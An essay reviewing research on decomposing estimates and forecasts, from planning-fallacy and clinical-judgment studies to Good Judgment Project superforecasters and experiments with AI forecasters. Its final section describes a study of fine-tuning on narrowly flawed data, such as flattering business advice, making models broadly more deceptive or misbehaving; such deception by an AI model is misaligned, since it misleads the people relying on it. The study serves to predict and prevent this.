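People often expect to finish a task sooner than they do, even when they know similar tasks have taken longer. This is called the planning fallacy. Kruger and Evans (2004) asked people how many days they would need to finish their Christmas shopping. *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration* (Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas) reports that people who first listed everyone they planned to buy gifts for gave longer estimates. Kruger and Evans found similar effects on other tasks, and the longer estimates were less biased.

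The direct estimates in those experiments were all too low, so anything that made people give larger numbers would have helped. But in Forsyth and Burt (2006), most estimates for short experimental tasks were already too long. In three experiments that Forsyth and Burt published in 2008, the times people gave for subtasks added up to more than the time other people gave for the whole task. Splitting reduced error when people would have underestimated the time, but made them overestimate it when they would otherwise have been about right.

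In *Bigger Not Better*, Peetz, Buehler and colleagues tested the same idea on predictions of spending. Participants predicted how much they would spend over a week, a weekend, a vacation or an event of their choice, and later reported what they had spent. Some listed their expected expenses before making the prediction, and the rest listed them afterwards. The correlations between predicted and actual spending measure how well the predictions distinguished high spenders from low spenders.

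| Spending on | Direct: predicted / actual | Listed first: predicted / actual | Correlation, direct → listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A week (first study) | $83 / $131 | $170 / $173 | 0.77 → 0.58 |
| A weekend | $60 / $73 | $117 / $79 | 0.80 → 0.19 |
| A vacation | $416 / $489 | $624 / $517 | 0.72 → 0.76 |
| A week (last study) | $112 / $150 | $179 / $180 | 0.41 → 0.71 |
| A chosen event | $48 / $51 | $105 / $80 | 0.94 → 0.72 |

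Making a list raised the predictions every time. For a week's spending, which people otherwise guessed much too low, it made the average prediction almost exactly right. For a weekend's spending, the average went from 19 percent too low to 49 percent too high. The correlation between predicted and actual spending fell in three comparisons and rose in two, so there is no sign that lists generally helped people predict their own spending.

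The lists were not very accurate. In the first study, people bought only about half of the items they had listed, and about half of what they bought was not on the list. The average total was right because the purchases people forgot to list roughly balanced the listed items they never bought.

Peetz and colleagues describe the direct predictions for weekends and vacations as unbiased, which is too favorable. For vacations, the direct predictions were 15 percent too low and the part-by-part predictions were 21 percent too high. These errors are too similar in size to show much about which method is better. Many people also dropped out, including 53 of the 119 recruited for the first study.

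Even the increase depends on which parts come to mind. In one experiment in *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, 152 students estimated how long it would take to format a dictionary entry. Students whose instructions mentioned adding italics and boldface, which is quick, gave shorter estimates than students whose instructions named no steps. Those whose instructions mentioned special phonetic characters, which take longer, gave the longest estimates on average. Nobody had to format the entry, so the experiment shows only that the wording changed the estimates.

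Other attempts to reduce the planning fallacy with lists have not clearly worked. Huang (2021) did not find that breaking up a to-do list reduced it. Carney (2023) found that listing steps lengthened estimates only when the uncertainty came from chance rather than a lack of knowledge, but had not yet compared the estimates with actual completion times. *Backward planning* (Wiese, Buehler and Griffin, 2016) cites evidence that lists have less effect when a task has few parts or is far in the future, and that detailed planning can even increase optimism.

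One reason may be that a list of subtasks leaves out the main causes of delay. Wiese and colleagues distinguish the time people spend working on a task from the date they finish it, and note that people are more optimistic about the date. Someone might correctly estimate that reading, drafting and checking a report will take ten hours in total, and still finish a week late because of other projects. Looking at when similar reports were finished would reveal the effect of such interruptions, which a more careful sum of the subtasks would miss. Wiese and colleagues say this method has reduced time and cost overruns on large construction projects. However, it requires comparable past projects, which are often hard to find.

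Research on software projects supports the value of comparable cases. Connolly and Dean (1997) compared split and direct estimates of the effort needed to write programs, and Wiese and colleagues count the study among those in which splitting was not effective. Jørgensen (2004) had seven teams of software professionals estimate one project bottom-up, by adding estimates for each activity, and another top-down, by estimating the whole project first. The top-down estimates seemed accurate only when a team remembered a very similar project, so Jørgensen recommended working bottom-up unless the estimators have such experience. Seven teams are too few to measure the difference in accuracy well.

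### Patients and job candidates

Doctors and employers often consider several features of a case and then form an overall opinion. The psychologist Hillel Einhorn (1972), in *Expert Measurement and Mechanical Combination*, tested these two steps separately. Doctors rated several features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, and then rated the overall severity of each patient's disease. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a statistical formula that combined the doctors' ratings of the separate features did predict survival.

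Splitting the case into parts was not enough for the doctors, who had already rated every feature when they gave their overall opinions. They had noticed useful information but did not combine it well. The spending experiments had a similar weakness, because participants priced each item on their lists but then made the overall prediction themselves. Edmundson's program, by contrast, combined the parts automatically.

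Kuncel and colleagues (2013) reviewed studies in which employers and universities combined information about applicants either by formula or by judgment. Formula-based predictions of job performance had an average correlation of 0.44 with later results, compared with 0.28 for experts' overall judgments. The formula and the experts both used test scores, interview ratings and similar information, so most of this difference comes from how they combined it.

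Inconsistency alone could produce a gap of that size. Suppose an expert gives each piece of information the same weight as the formula, on average, but the weights change from one applicant to the next because of mood, fatigue or the order of the files. If the resulting errors have nothing to do with job performance, then

expert's correlation with performance = formula's correlation with performance × expert's correlation with the formula.

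An expert whose ratings correlated 0.64 with the formula's would score 0.44 × 0.64, or 0.28. In practice, experts may also use the wrong weights or let irrelevant details sway them.

Supporters of overall judgment reply that a formula cannot allow for unusual facts. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema tonight. An expert who can see that the man has just broken his leg should overrule it. But experts who overrule a formula whenever a case feels unusual bring back the inconsistency that it removed, as the people who adjusted the best available sales forecast did.

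Ratings of separate features can also be more consistent without being more accurate. Arkes and colleagues (2010) compared separate and overall ratings of colleges and job applicants. Neither they nor Cho, who used hypothetical jobs, could check the ratings against how things turned out.

Einhorn could choose the weights in his formula because he knew how long each patient had lived. Someone without outcome data can instead give every feature the same weight. Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that these formulas often predict better than experts do, as long as the experts have chosen relevant features and know whether each one raises or lowers the outcome.

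Another option, called judgmental bootstrapping, is to fit a formula to an expert's past ratings and use it in the expert's place. Fildes and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Hardy and others that tested a version of this method for situations without outcome data. The formula applies the expert's usual weights to every case, which removes the effects of mood and fatigue, but it also copies the expert's mistaken beliefs. If a manager wrongly thinks that confident applicants make better engineers, a formula fitted to that manager's ratings will favour confident applicants every time.

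## Do superforecasters owe their accuracy to breaking questions up?

Superforecasters, the most accurate volunteers in a large forecasting tournament, often break questions up, and the people who train them recommend it. But no experiment has shown that this is why their forecasts are good. In the tournament's main training experiment, a course of less than an hour improved people's scores, but breaking questions up was not among the principles it taught. Studies of what accurate forecasters write link accuracy more clearly to using base rates than to breaking questions up.

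### The Good Judgment Project

IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran a forecasting tournament from September 2011 to May 2015, with a new round each year. Five university-based teams competed, and the Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won. Its volunteers gave probabilities for events such as a Russian missile test or a no-fly zone in Syria. According to *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019), the events were generally between a month and a year away.

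IARPA wanted teams to beat the simple average of a crowd's forecasts by 50 percent in the fourth year. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) says the project did this in its first year. He credits better recruits, teamwork, training, and an algorithm that gave more weight to the best forecasters and then moved the combined forecast closer to 0 or 100 percent.

Each year, the project picked the top 2 percent of its forecasters, called them superforecasters and put them in teams together. About 70 percent kept that status the following year, so most of them had not just been lucky. Kokotajlo also quotes a finding from Tetlock and Gardner's book that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead.

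This way of choosing superforecasters makes it hard to say why they do well. The project's best forecasters scored higher on tests of intelligence and political knowledge, changed their forecasts more often, and spent longer on each question. The average time per question in the second year was only 3.6 minutes, which is hardly enough to research several sub-questions, so forecasters who split questions carefully were probably also those who worked hardest. Superforecasters also had the advantage of working together. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues think superforecasters' accuracy probably came from a mix of selection and team dynamics (*Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*).

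### Polonium in Arafat's remains

Tetlock and Gardner call their way of splitting a question "Fermi-izing". The forecaster separates what can be known from what can't, and makes a best guess about each part. Their main example concerns Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, who died in November 2004 of an unknown cause. Commoncog's blog post *How the Superforecasters Do It* quotes their account at length.

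In July 2012, a Swiss institute reported unnaturally high levels of polonium-210, a radioactive element that can kill if swallowed, on some of Arafat's belongings. His widow then allowed Swiss and French teams to test his remains. IARPA asked whether either team would find elevated levels of polonium.

The forecaster's first task is to answer that question, which was about what two laboratories would find, regardless of who was responsible. Many people would instead ask themselves an easier question, whether Israel had poisoned Arafat. Tetlock says that some forecasters with strong views took the question as an attack on Israel and answered no.

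Next, the forecaster asks what a positive result would require. The laboratories had to be able to detect polonium eight years after death. An article in the London Review of Books gives the half-life of polonium-210 as 138 days, so eight years is about 21 half-lives. Decay alone would leave less than a two-millionth of the original dose. But a positive result from either laboratory would be enough.

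The forecaster then needs a starting probability. Tetlock and Gardner recommend getting it from the outside view, by asking how often such things happen in similar cases. Nobody had a record of how often investigators find poison when they dig up a famous person's body. Tetlock and Gardner reasoned that the chance must be at least 20 percent, because courts and medical investigators had thought the case worth pursuing, and at most 80 percent, because clearer evidence would have come out before the burial. They took the midpoint, 50 percent.

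The forecaster only then turns to the inside view, the details of the particular case. Gardner (2016), in *Superforecasting*, a set of slides named after the book, lists three ways the answer could be yes: Israel poisoned Arafat, a Palestinian rival poisoned him, or someone planted the polonium. Each explanation has its own requirements. If Israel did it, it must have had or obtained polonium, wanted Arafat dead badly enough to take a big risk, and had a way to get the poison into him. The forecaster researches each requirement, does the same for the other explanations, and then adjusts the starting estimate.

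Fermi-izing is looser than decomposition as researchers usually define it, because the passages that Commoncog quotes give no rule for combining the parts. The list tells the forecaster what to look up, and the final number is still a judgment. A forecaster who wanted to recombine the parts explicitly could do it with conditional probabilities. Suppose there was a 40 percent chance that someone had poisoned Arafat with polonium and a 10 percent chance that someone had planted it recently. Suppose also that the laboratories had a 20 percent chance of detecting eight-year-old polonium and a 90 percent chance of detecting polonium planted recently, which would have had little time to decay. If only one of these things could have happened, the chance of a positive result was

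0.4 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 17 percent.

Planting accounts for more than half of the total, although poisoning was four times as likely. Someone who asked only whether Arafat had been poisoned would have missed the possibility of planting.

Forecasters can easily overestimate how much the second laboratory raises the chance of a positive result. If each laboratory had a 50 percent chance of a positive result and the two results were independent, the chance of at least one would be 75 percent. But both were testing the same remains, so if one found nothing because the polonium had decayed, the other probably would find nothing too. That makes the chance of at least one positive result closer to 50 percent.

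The Swiss scientists found 18 times the normal amount of polonium, according to The Week's *What is polonium?*, so the answer was yes. Tetlock says the best superforecasters had listed the ways a positive test could come about, which put them on the higher side of "maybe". If that means 65 percent, their Brier score was 0.12. Someone who had jumped to the conclusion that Israel killed Arafat, and was therefore 95 percent sure of a positive test, would have scored better, at 0.0025. The invented figures above would have scored 0.69, much worse than the 0.25 for sticking with the starting estimate of 50 percent. We can't tell from the score on one question whether a forecaster reasoned carefully or had a prejudice that happened to point the right way.

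### What an hour of training taught

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports a much better test of the project's methods. Each year of the tournament, the project randomly assigned some forecasters to a training course and others to a control group. The course took about an hour at most. The table gives the results for people who worked alone and tried more than 30 questions that year. The Brier scores are on the original 0-to-2 scale.

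| Year | Training | Untrained people | Trained people | Untrained score | Trained score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Probability | 152 | 119 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 1 | Scenarios | 152 | 113 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 11% |
| 2 | Combined | 194 | 205 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | CHAMPS KNOW | 116 | 97 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | CHAMPS KNOW | 131 | 102 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

The gain was statistically significant every year. (The paper's abstract gives the range as 6 to 11 percent, and its text swaps the two groups in year 4.) The comparison leaves out people who answered too few questions, which may be a weakness. Karvetski and colleagues say the project started with roughly 200 people in each group in year 1. If so, more people were left out of the trained group than the other group, and the trained people who remained may have been unusually keen. But this can't explain the results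 in year 2, when the two groups were almost equal in size and the gain was largest.

In its first year, the project tried two training courses, and their results give a hint about splitting. One course taught forecasters to use base rates, past trends, averages of several forecasts and statistical models, and warned them about common biases. The other, which was closer to decomposition, taught them to make their probabilities add up correctly, question their assumptions, identify the main causes at work, and consider the best and worst cases. The two courses produced almost the same improvement. Perhaps both sets of lessons worked equally well, or perhaps most of the benefit came from something they shared, such as the warnings about bias.

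From the third year, the course used ten principles with the acronym CHAMPS KNOW, none of which is decomposition. The word appears in the title of the paper's list of principles, but there it refers to spelling out the acronym. Some of the advice might lead a forecaster to split a question, for instance by estimating what each of the "power players" will do. But the course did not tell people to estimate the parts and recombine them, so its success is not evidence that doing so works.

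### Ticking boxes

In the fourth year, the project asked trained forecasters to tick the principles they had used whenever they explained a forecast. Chang and colleagues collected 6,714 explanations, of which 69 percent had at least one tick. They then checked which ticked principles were associated with more accurate forecasts.

| Principle | Explanations | Average score (lower is better) | Significant link with accuracy |
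|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | 580 | 0.17 | Better |
| Hunt for the right information | 2,992 | 0.38 | None |
| Adjust and update forecasts | 1,239 | 0.44 | None |
| Mathematical and statistical models | 453 | 0.26 | None |
| Post-mortem analysis | 88 | 1.04 | Worse |
| Select the right questions to answer | 330 | 0.26 | None |
| Know the power players | 1,506 | 0.36 | None |
| Norms and protocols of institutions | 847 | 0.44 | None |
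| Other perspectives | 531 | 0.63 | Worse |
| Wildcards, accidents and black swans | 400 | 0.40 | None |

A comparison class is a set of similar past cases from which a forecaster can take a base rate. Using comparison classes was the only principle significantly linked to better forecasts.

Forecasters chose which boxes to tick, so this does not show that comparison classes made their forecasts better. Chang and colleagues say that post-mortems probably look harmful because people conduct them after a bad forecast. Kokotajlo similarly suggests that comparison classes may look helpful because questions with a good comparison class are easier. Chang and colleagues adjusted scores for the difficulty of each question, which should remove much of that effect but not the effect of skill. If better forecasters are more likely to look up base rates, ticking the comparison-class box will be associated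 with good scores even if looking them up does nothing. The analysis also treats every explanation as independent, although the same people wrote many of them, so the associations are less certain than they look.

Oddly, explanations with no ticks also had a better average score (0.37) than those with ticks (0.42). These results don't show that people should ignore their training, and the first row of the table doesn't measure the effect of using comparison classes.

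Forecasters had no box to tick for splitting a question. Someone who divided a question into three parts and found a base rate for each would probably have ticked "comparison classes", and the data would not show the split.

### What accurate forecasters write

Karvetski and colleagues used a computer to analyse the explanations themselves rather than relying on ticks. They trained a program to recognise comparison classes, using 200 explanations from a 2019 tournament. The words that most influenced its ratings included "year", "last", "average" and "between". Its ratings correlated at 0.52 with those of human readers. A second program rated each explanation's dialectical complexity, which is psychologists' term for how far it weighs conflicting points of view.

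They applied both programs to two sets of forecasts. The first came from 485 people hired through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, who took part in the 2019 tournament. The second came from the Good Judgment Project and contained 69,263 first forecasts on 481 questions. The table shows how strongly each feature correlated with a person's accuracy.

| Feature of the explanations | Correlation with accuracy, 2019 | Correlation with accuracy, Good Judgment Project |
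|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Dialectical complexity | 0.20 | 0.28 |

Both features predicted accuracy better than explanation length did, but a correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in accuracy between forecasters.

The comparison also shows that we can learn little from the ticks. In year 4, forecasters' own ticks for comparison classes correlated with accuracy at only 0.15, compared with 0.33 for the program's ratings. Forecasters who ticked "other perspectives" did worse than average, yet those whose writing weighed opposing views did better.

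Karvetski and colleagues did not measure decomposition. Their program may have picked up some of it, because a forecaster who finds a rate for each of several parts will use words like "average" and "last year" more often than one who finds a single rate. But the program treats those words the same way when a forecaster looks up only one number.

Their figures also suggest that training explains only a small part of superforecasters' success. Relative to untrained people working alone, training added 0.09 standard deviations of accuracy, working in a team added 0.18, and being a superforecaster added another 0.23. Training therefore accounts for less than a fifth of the total advantage of a trained superforecaster in a team. The project promoted the top 2 percent of every experimental group, including the untrained ones, so some people became superforecasters without taking the course. Skill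 at splitting questions could explain part of the remaining 0.23, but so could intelligence, effort and better teammates.

Writing out one's reasoning in the approved form did little by itself to improve accuracy. In the fourth year, the project told some forecasters that it would judge them on how well their explanations followed the CHAMPS KNOW principles. According to the same analysis, these forecasters wrote explanations about 21 words longer, but their forecasts were only 0.04 standard deviations more accurate.

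### A base rate for each part

Forecasters can use splitting and base rates together. Kokotajlo summarises the method in Tetlock and Gardner's book as breaking the question up, taking the outside view of each part (and of the whole question, if possible), and then cautiously adjusting for the details of the case. The forecaster repeats this with other ways of splitting the question until the extra work is no longer worthwhile.

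Splitting the question helps here because the parts of an unusual event are often less unusual than the event itself. Suppose someone asks whether two countries will sign and ratify a trade agreement within a year, and no close precedent exists. The forecaster might find that 8 of 10 comparable negotiations led to a signature within a year, and that parliaments ratified 15 of 25 comparable agreements within a few months of signing. The estimate is then 0.8 × 0.6, or 48 percent. The second rate is correctly conditional on signature, because it counts only signed agreements. It could still be too high if the countries are likely to sign near the end of the year, which would leave little time to ratify.

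Splitting a question may only add error when the whole question has a good comparison class. Commoncog retells a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose team was writing a textbook for Israeli schools. The team expected to finish in two or three years, based on their own progress. They then learned that most such teams had taken about seven years and many had never finished, and their own book took eight years. Carefully adding up the time needed for each remaining chapter would probably have missed the causes of delay, as lists of subtasks often do.

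Comparison classes can also mislead. One question in the 2019 tournament asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile between June and September. One forecaster took an inside view, writing that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths for attention when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last known launch of this kind had been in 2017. Karvetski and colleagues expect forecasters who reason like the second to do better in the long run, but they accept that insight into an unusual leader will sometimes beat a crude comparison. Splitting a question makes the forecaster choose a comparison for every part without showing which one is right, so there are more chances to choose well or badly.

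### What forecasters recommend

Forecasters still teach and use decomposition. In July 2025, Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, published *Inside a Superforecaster's Toolbox*, which advises readers to break a big question into sub-questions, estimate each one independently, and recombine them. Estimating each one independently is risky when the sub-questions form a chain of required steps, as Silver's low forecast for Trump suggests.

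*Forecasting Best Practices*, from the American policy research organisation RAND, interviews two researchers who did well in a small tournament there. Joseph Matveyenko, who had the best accuracy score from May to September, says that numeracy helps "but decomposition matters more". To forecast a mayoral election in which voters ranked the candidates, he studied how votes would transfer from round to round. Chris Adams, who wrote the tournament's best explanation in September, had not read *Superforecasting*. He usually compiled past figures, extrapolated from them, and asked what might make the extrapolation wrong. To forecast whether Vladimir Putin would cease to be president, he reasoned as an actuary would.

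These accounts show that successful forecasters break questions up, but not that doing so makes them successful. RAND interviewed only people who had done well, so its interviews cannot show whether those who did badly broke questions up just as often. If they did, the habit would not explain the difference in their results. Matveyenko also began with base rates, used statistical models and updated often, and any of these might explain his score.

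Some descriptions of the research overstate the evidence. Good Judgment's *Philip Tetlock’s 10 Commandments of Superforecasting* lists breaking problems apart among behaviours it calls "experimentally demonstrated" to improve accuracy. The book makes a narrower claim. In a sentence that Kokotajlo quotes, it says the guidelines distil themes from the book and from "training systems that have been experimentally demonstrated to boost accuracy". The experiments tested the training as a whole, and splitting questions was not one of the training's listed principles. In another session of the 2015 class, published by Edge (2015), Tetlock describes the commandments as the best practices of the tournament's best forecasters, which is a claim about what those people did.

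### Testing splitting on its own

No published experiment appears to have isolated the effect of splitting questions on the accuracy of superforecasters or of the other forecasters in the tournament. Chang and colleagues say they designed the training to win the tournament rather than to find out which parts worked, and they recommend testing each principle separately. Splitting questions is not one of those principles, so it would have to be added. The test would also have to separate the effect of splitting from that of using base rates, for example by teaching one group to split questions, a second to use base rates, a third to do both, and a fourth to do neither.

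Such an experiment would need many people. In the first two years of the training experiment, Brier scores had a standard deviation of about 0.085 on the 0-to-2 scale. With 100 people in each group, a comparison of two groups would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement of about 9 percent, which is as large as the benefit of the whole course. Detecting a 2 percent improvement equally reliably would take about 2,000 people in each group. The project assigned more than 12,000 forecasters to groups in its final year, but Chang and colleagues' comparison for that year included only 233 people. Asking each forecaster to split a randomly chosen half of their questions would require fewer people, because it would compare forecasters with themselves. However, some might still split the other questions in their heads when told not to.

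## What do tests with AI forecasters add?

Researchers can ask a language model to forecast the same question hundreds of times, with and without breaking it into parts, and each run starts with no memory of the others. This would be impractical with people, because they remember their earlier forecasts.

So far, these tests give only weak support to splitting. Telling a model to split a question has not made its forecasts more accurate. Researching several sub-questions seems to help, but extra research on the original question might help just as much. The clearest result is that recomposition works better when the model combining the forecasts can read the reasons behind them.

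A model may have learned the answer in training, so the tests must use questions about events after its training data ends. Recent models also reason at length before they answer and may break up a question without being told to, which would make it harder to measure the effect of telling them to do so.

### Telling a model to split

In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave four language models 100 yes-or-no questions about events up to the end of 2024, such as whether the company X would declare bankruptcy that year. The questions came from ForecastBench, a widely used test of AI forecasters. Each model answered every question under 38 prompts, or sets of instructions. The control prompt asked only for a probability, and the other 37 added to it or changed it.

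The table shows how some of these prompts changed the Brier score. A positive number means that the forecasts got worse.

| Prompt | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Frequency in similar cases | −0.014 |
| Base rate first | −0.011 |
| Time decomposition | −0.008 |
| Event decomposition | +0.007 |
| Fermi estimate | +0.008 |
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |

In the main analysis, Bayesian reasoning, which means starting with a probability and revising it for each piece of evidence, made forecasts significantly less accurate. No other difference in this table was significant. A simpler analysis also found small but significant gains from the top two prompts, which fits the link between comparison classes and accuracy in the Good Judgment Project.

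The test was precise enough to rule out a large benefit from two of the splitting prompts. The reported statistics imply 95 percent confidence intervals of about −0.002 to +0.018 for the Fermi prompt and −0.004 to +0.018 for event decomposition. The models' average scores were between 0.21 and 0.23, so neither prompt is likely to have improved them by more than about 2 percent. Time decomposition may have helped more, since its interval runs from about −0.019 to +0.003.

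In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues tried longer prompts on six models, including two that reason before answering. One prompt, written by superforecasters, resembles conditional decomposition. The model estimates the odds of the event, generates two or three related statements, re-estimates the odds assuming each statement in turn is true, and then gives a final answer. This prompt worsened the Brier score by 0.023 and was the only one of the 18 new prompts with a significant effect.

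That prompt leaves out half of the calculation, namely how likely each related statement is and what the odds of the event would be if the statement were false. A traveller following it would estimate the chance of a delay if it snows, then guess the overall chance of a delay without estimating the chance of snow. If most of the related statements favour the event, the final answer may drift upwards. The average forecast under this prompt was 50 percent, while individual models averaged between about 41 and 45 percent across all prompts.

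All six models date from 2024, and newer ones forecast much better. The six also had no access to the web, so the prompts could only draw out information already in the model. Some questions were hard to break into parts, such as whether a French airport would be warmer on 15 December than on 8 December. A forecaster who splits a question to decide what to look up might benefit more.

### Researching the parts

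In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) tested that kind of splitting on 500 questions about late 2025, such as whether US regulators would approve a particular eye drug by the end of the year. For each question, an AI agent wrote three to five sub-questions. GPT-5 researched and forecast each one, and Gemini 3 Pro then used all of this material to make the final forecast. In the comparison condition, Gemini 3 Pro saw only GPT-5's research on the main question.

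With sub-questions, the Brier score fell from 0.141 to 0.132, an improvement of about 6 percent. To see how far this depended on the particular questions, Bosse and colleagues drew 10,000 random samples from the 500 questions. The forecasts with sub-questions scored better in 94.4 percent of the samples. This share is just short of the usual 95 percent threshold, even for a one-sided test, although Bosse and colleagues describe the improvement as significant in their abstract.

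GPT-5 researched the sub-questions two days after the main questions, so fresher news may explain some of the gain, but probably only a small part. About 29 percent of the full question set resolved yes. If the same was true of these 500, and the events were spread evenly over the eleven weeks the questions covered, about four would have happened in those two days. Moving four forecasts from 50 percent to certainty would account for about a fifth of the improvement.

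The difference in effort is a bigger problem. The split condition used four to six times as many rounds of research, and Bosse and colleagues call it "higher-effort research". They wanted to know whether more effort improves forecasts on their questions, so they did not need to separate effort from splitting. A fair test of splitting would give the undivided question the same number of research rounds.

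The gain also came entirely from calibration. Calibration error fell from 0.026 to 0.008, but resolution, where higher is better, fell slightly from 0.091 to 0.083, so the extra research did not help the model tell likely events from unlikely ones. Some of the improvement in calibration may be luck, because the same forecaster without sub-questions had an error of only 0.013 on the full set of 1,499 questions.

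### Can models choose good sub-questions?

A model that picks uninformative sub-questions will waste its research. In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to write one sub-question for each of 293 questions from a prediction market. Each sub-question had to be one that events would settle within a given 30-day period. For a question about a US recession, for example, a model might ask whether investment in AI data centres will stop growing in the next six months. A sub-question about whether the economy will "show signs of weakness" would be too vague to settle.

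An AI agent worked out when the answer to each sub-question became known, and the researchers compared the market's average price in the 24 hours before that time with its average in the 24 hours after. The answer to a good sub-question should move the price. The three strongest models narrowly beat a baseline that picked the time at random, and the weaker models did not clearly beat it.

In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) report that the best model scored 0.016 bits of information, about the score for a market that moves from 50 to 57.5 percent. The baseline scored 0.007, which is roughly equivalent to a move from 50 to 55 percent. The measure may understate the value of some sub-questions, because traders often guess the answer before it is official. Dai and colleagues also found that sub-questions from the better-scoring models improved other forecasters'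 predictions on average.

Reber and colleagues instead tested whether a model can predict where its own forecasts will disagree. AI forecasters wrote nine forecasts for each of 59 college basketball games and about 30 for each of 15 other events. Without seeing these forecasts, a model listed the sub-questions on which it expected them to differ. The researchers then compared the forecasts in pairs to find the actual disagreements. For one game, the model listed whether free throws would decide the result, but the forecasts differed on points such as whether one team had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

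The two lists overlapped less than if the researchers had pooled all the sub-questions and split them at random, which suggests that a single list written in advance will miss a lot. In the basketball games, the number of distinct disagreements rose from four with two forecasts to 28 with nine, and showed no sign of levelling off. The model's list may still be useful, because it can include an important sub-question to which every forecast gives the same wrong answer.

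### Numbers or reasons?

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested whether seeing the reasons behind each answer helps a forecaster combine its answers to related questions. For each of 1,587 ForecastBench questions, they had an AI model write roughly six related ones, covering the opposite event, sets of alternatives of which exactly one had to happen, and broader or narrower versions of the same event. GPT-5.1, with access to web search, forecast every question separately. A smaller model, which the researchers had trained on earlier questions with known outcomes, then read each group and revised the forecasts.

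An example in the paper shows why the reasons might matter. Suppose the forecaster gives a candidate a 40 percent chance of winning by at least 1 percent of the vote and a 50 percent chance of winning by at least 5 percent. These forecasts contradict each other, because anyone who wins by at least 5 percent also wins by at least 1 percent. The smallest adjustment that removes the contradiction, like the coherence adjustment of human judgments, changes both forecasts to 45 percent. If the true chances are 50 and 40 percent, both forecasts improve. If they are 40 and 30 percent, the first forecast was exactly right and the adjustment makes it wrong.

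If one forecast rests on the party's internal politics and the other on the economy and the polls, a model that reads both sets of reasons can form a view from all of the evidence. The two numbers alone are not enough to judge which forecast to trust.

The table shows how several methods changed the Brier score of the original forecasts.

| Method | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Trained model reads related forecasts with reasons | −9.3% |
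| Trained model reads ten forecasts of the same question with reasons | −8.9% |
| Plain average of ten forecasts of the same question | −6.6% |
| GPT-5.1 reads related forecasts with reasons | −5.8% |
| Smallest adjustment that makes the numbers consistent | −2.8% |
| Trained model reads related forecasts without reasons | −2.7% |
| GPT-5.1 makes related forecasts consistent without reasons | +4.0% |

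Withholding the reasons reduced the trained model's gain from 9.3 to 2.7 percent (p = 0.0002). Both versions learned from the same past outcomes, so training cannot explain the gap. GPT-5.1 also did much better with reasons than without them, although its instructions in the two conditions differed in other ways too.

GPT-5.1's reasons consisted of a brief explanation, up to five points on each side, and up to five uncertainties. Even a short summary like this can pass on evidence that the other searches missed, or show that two forecasts rely on the same poll, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it seems. Whoever recombines a split estimate should therefore receive the reasons for each part as well as the number. Bosse and colleagues did this when they gave Gemini 3 Pro the research on each sub-question.

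The same experiment comes closest to comparing the methods at equal effort. Reading ten forecasts of the same question worked about as well as reading forecasts of different questions, seven on average (p = 0.78). The plain average of ten forecasts was not significantly worse (p = 0.21). Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from making several attempts and reading the reasons for them. Asking different questions made the forecasts more consistent with each other but added little or no accuracy.

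However, these related questions were not parts of the original in the usual sense, because none of them had to concern a cause of the event or a step towards it. Asking why a candidate might win could turn up evidence that asking about the margin of victory would not.

### Learning from past cases

A formula can also combine the parts if past cases are available to set its weights. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried this on a problem in AI safety in *Alignment Forecasting*. Fine-tuning a model (training it further) on data with a narrow flaw can make it misbehave much more widely. A model that learns to flatter people who ask for business advice, for instance, might also become more deceptive. Chen and colleagues asked forecasters to predict, before training, whether a dataset would make a particular model more prone to one of 16 kinds of misbehaviour.

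Their own forecaster splits this question into four signals:

- how often this kind of misbehaviour increased in earlier training runs
- how coherently the dataset pushes a model towards it
- how coherently the dataset pushes a model towards whichever kind of misbehaviour it encourages most
- how often the model already misbehaved in this way before training

AI models read the dataset and score the second and third signals. A logistic regression, a standard formula for estimating probabilities, then combines all four signals using weights learned from more than 2,300 cases with known outcomes.

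The main measure of accuracy was the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a random case where misbehaviour increased than to a random one where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5. On 426 new cases, the decomposed forecaster scored 0.801, while 17 leading AI models that answered the question directly scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of splitting, because the 17 models had not seen the outcomes of the earlier training runs. Other results in the paper show how much those outcomes contributed.

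| Forecaster | Uses past outcomes? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best leading model, answering directly | No | 0.653 |
| Formula without the base rate | For the weights only | 0.655 |
| Model trained on past outcomes, no split | Yes | 0.682 |
| Base rate alone | Yes | 0.713 |
| Formula without the signals from reading the dataset | Yes | 0.736 |
| Leading model given all four signals | For the base rate only | 0.785 |
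| Formula with all four signals | Yes | 0.801 |

The base rate alone, which comes entirely from past outcomes, beat every leading model. Without the base rate, the formula only matched the best of those models. Most of the decomposed forecaster's lead therefore depended on information the other models lacked. Reading the dataset added about 0.06 to the score.

Splitting still seems to have been a good way to use the past outcomes. A different model that learned from them without a split scored only 0.682, though the change of model makes the comparison inexact. The base rate also cannot help a developer choose between two datasets, because it gives both the same probability of a given misbehaviour, such as deception. When Chen and colleagues compared cases within each kind of misbehaviour, the base rate alone scored exactly 0.5, and the full formula scored 0.792.

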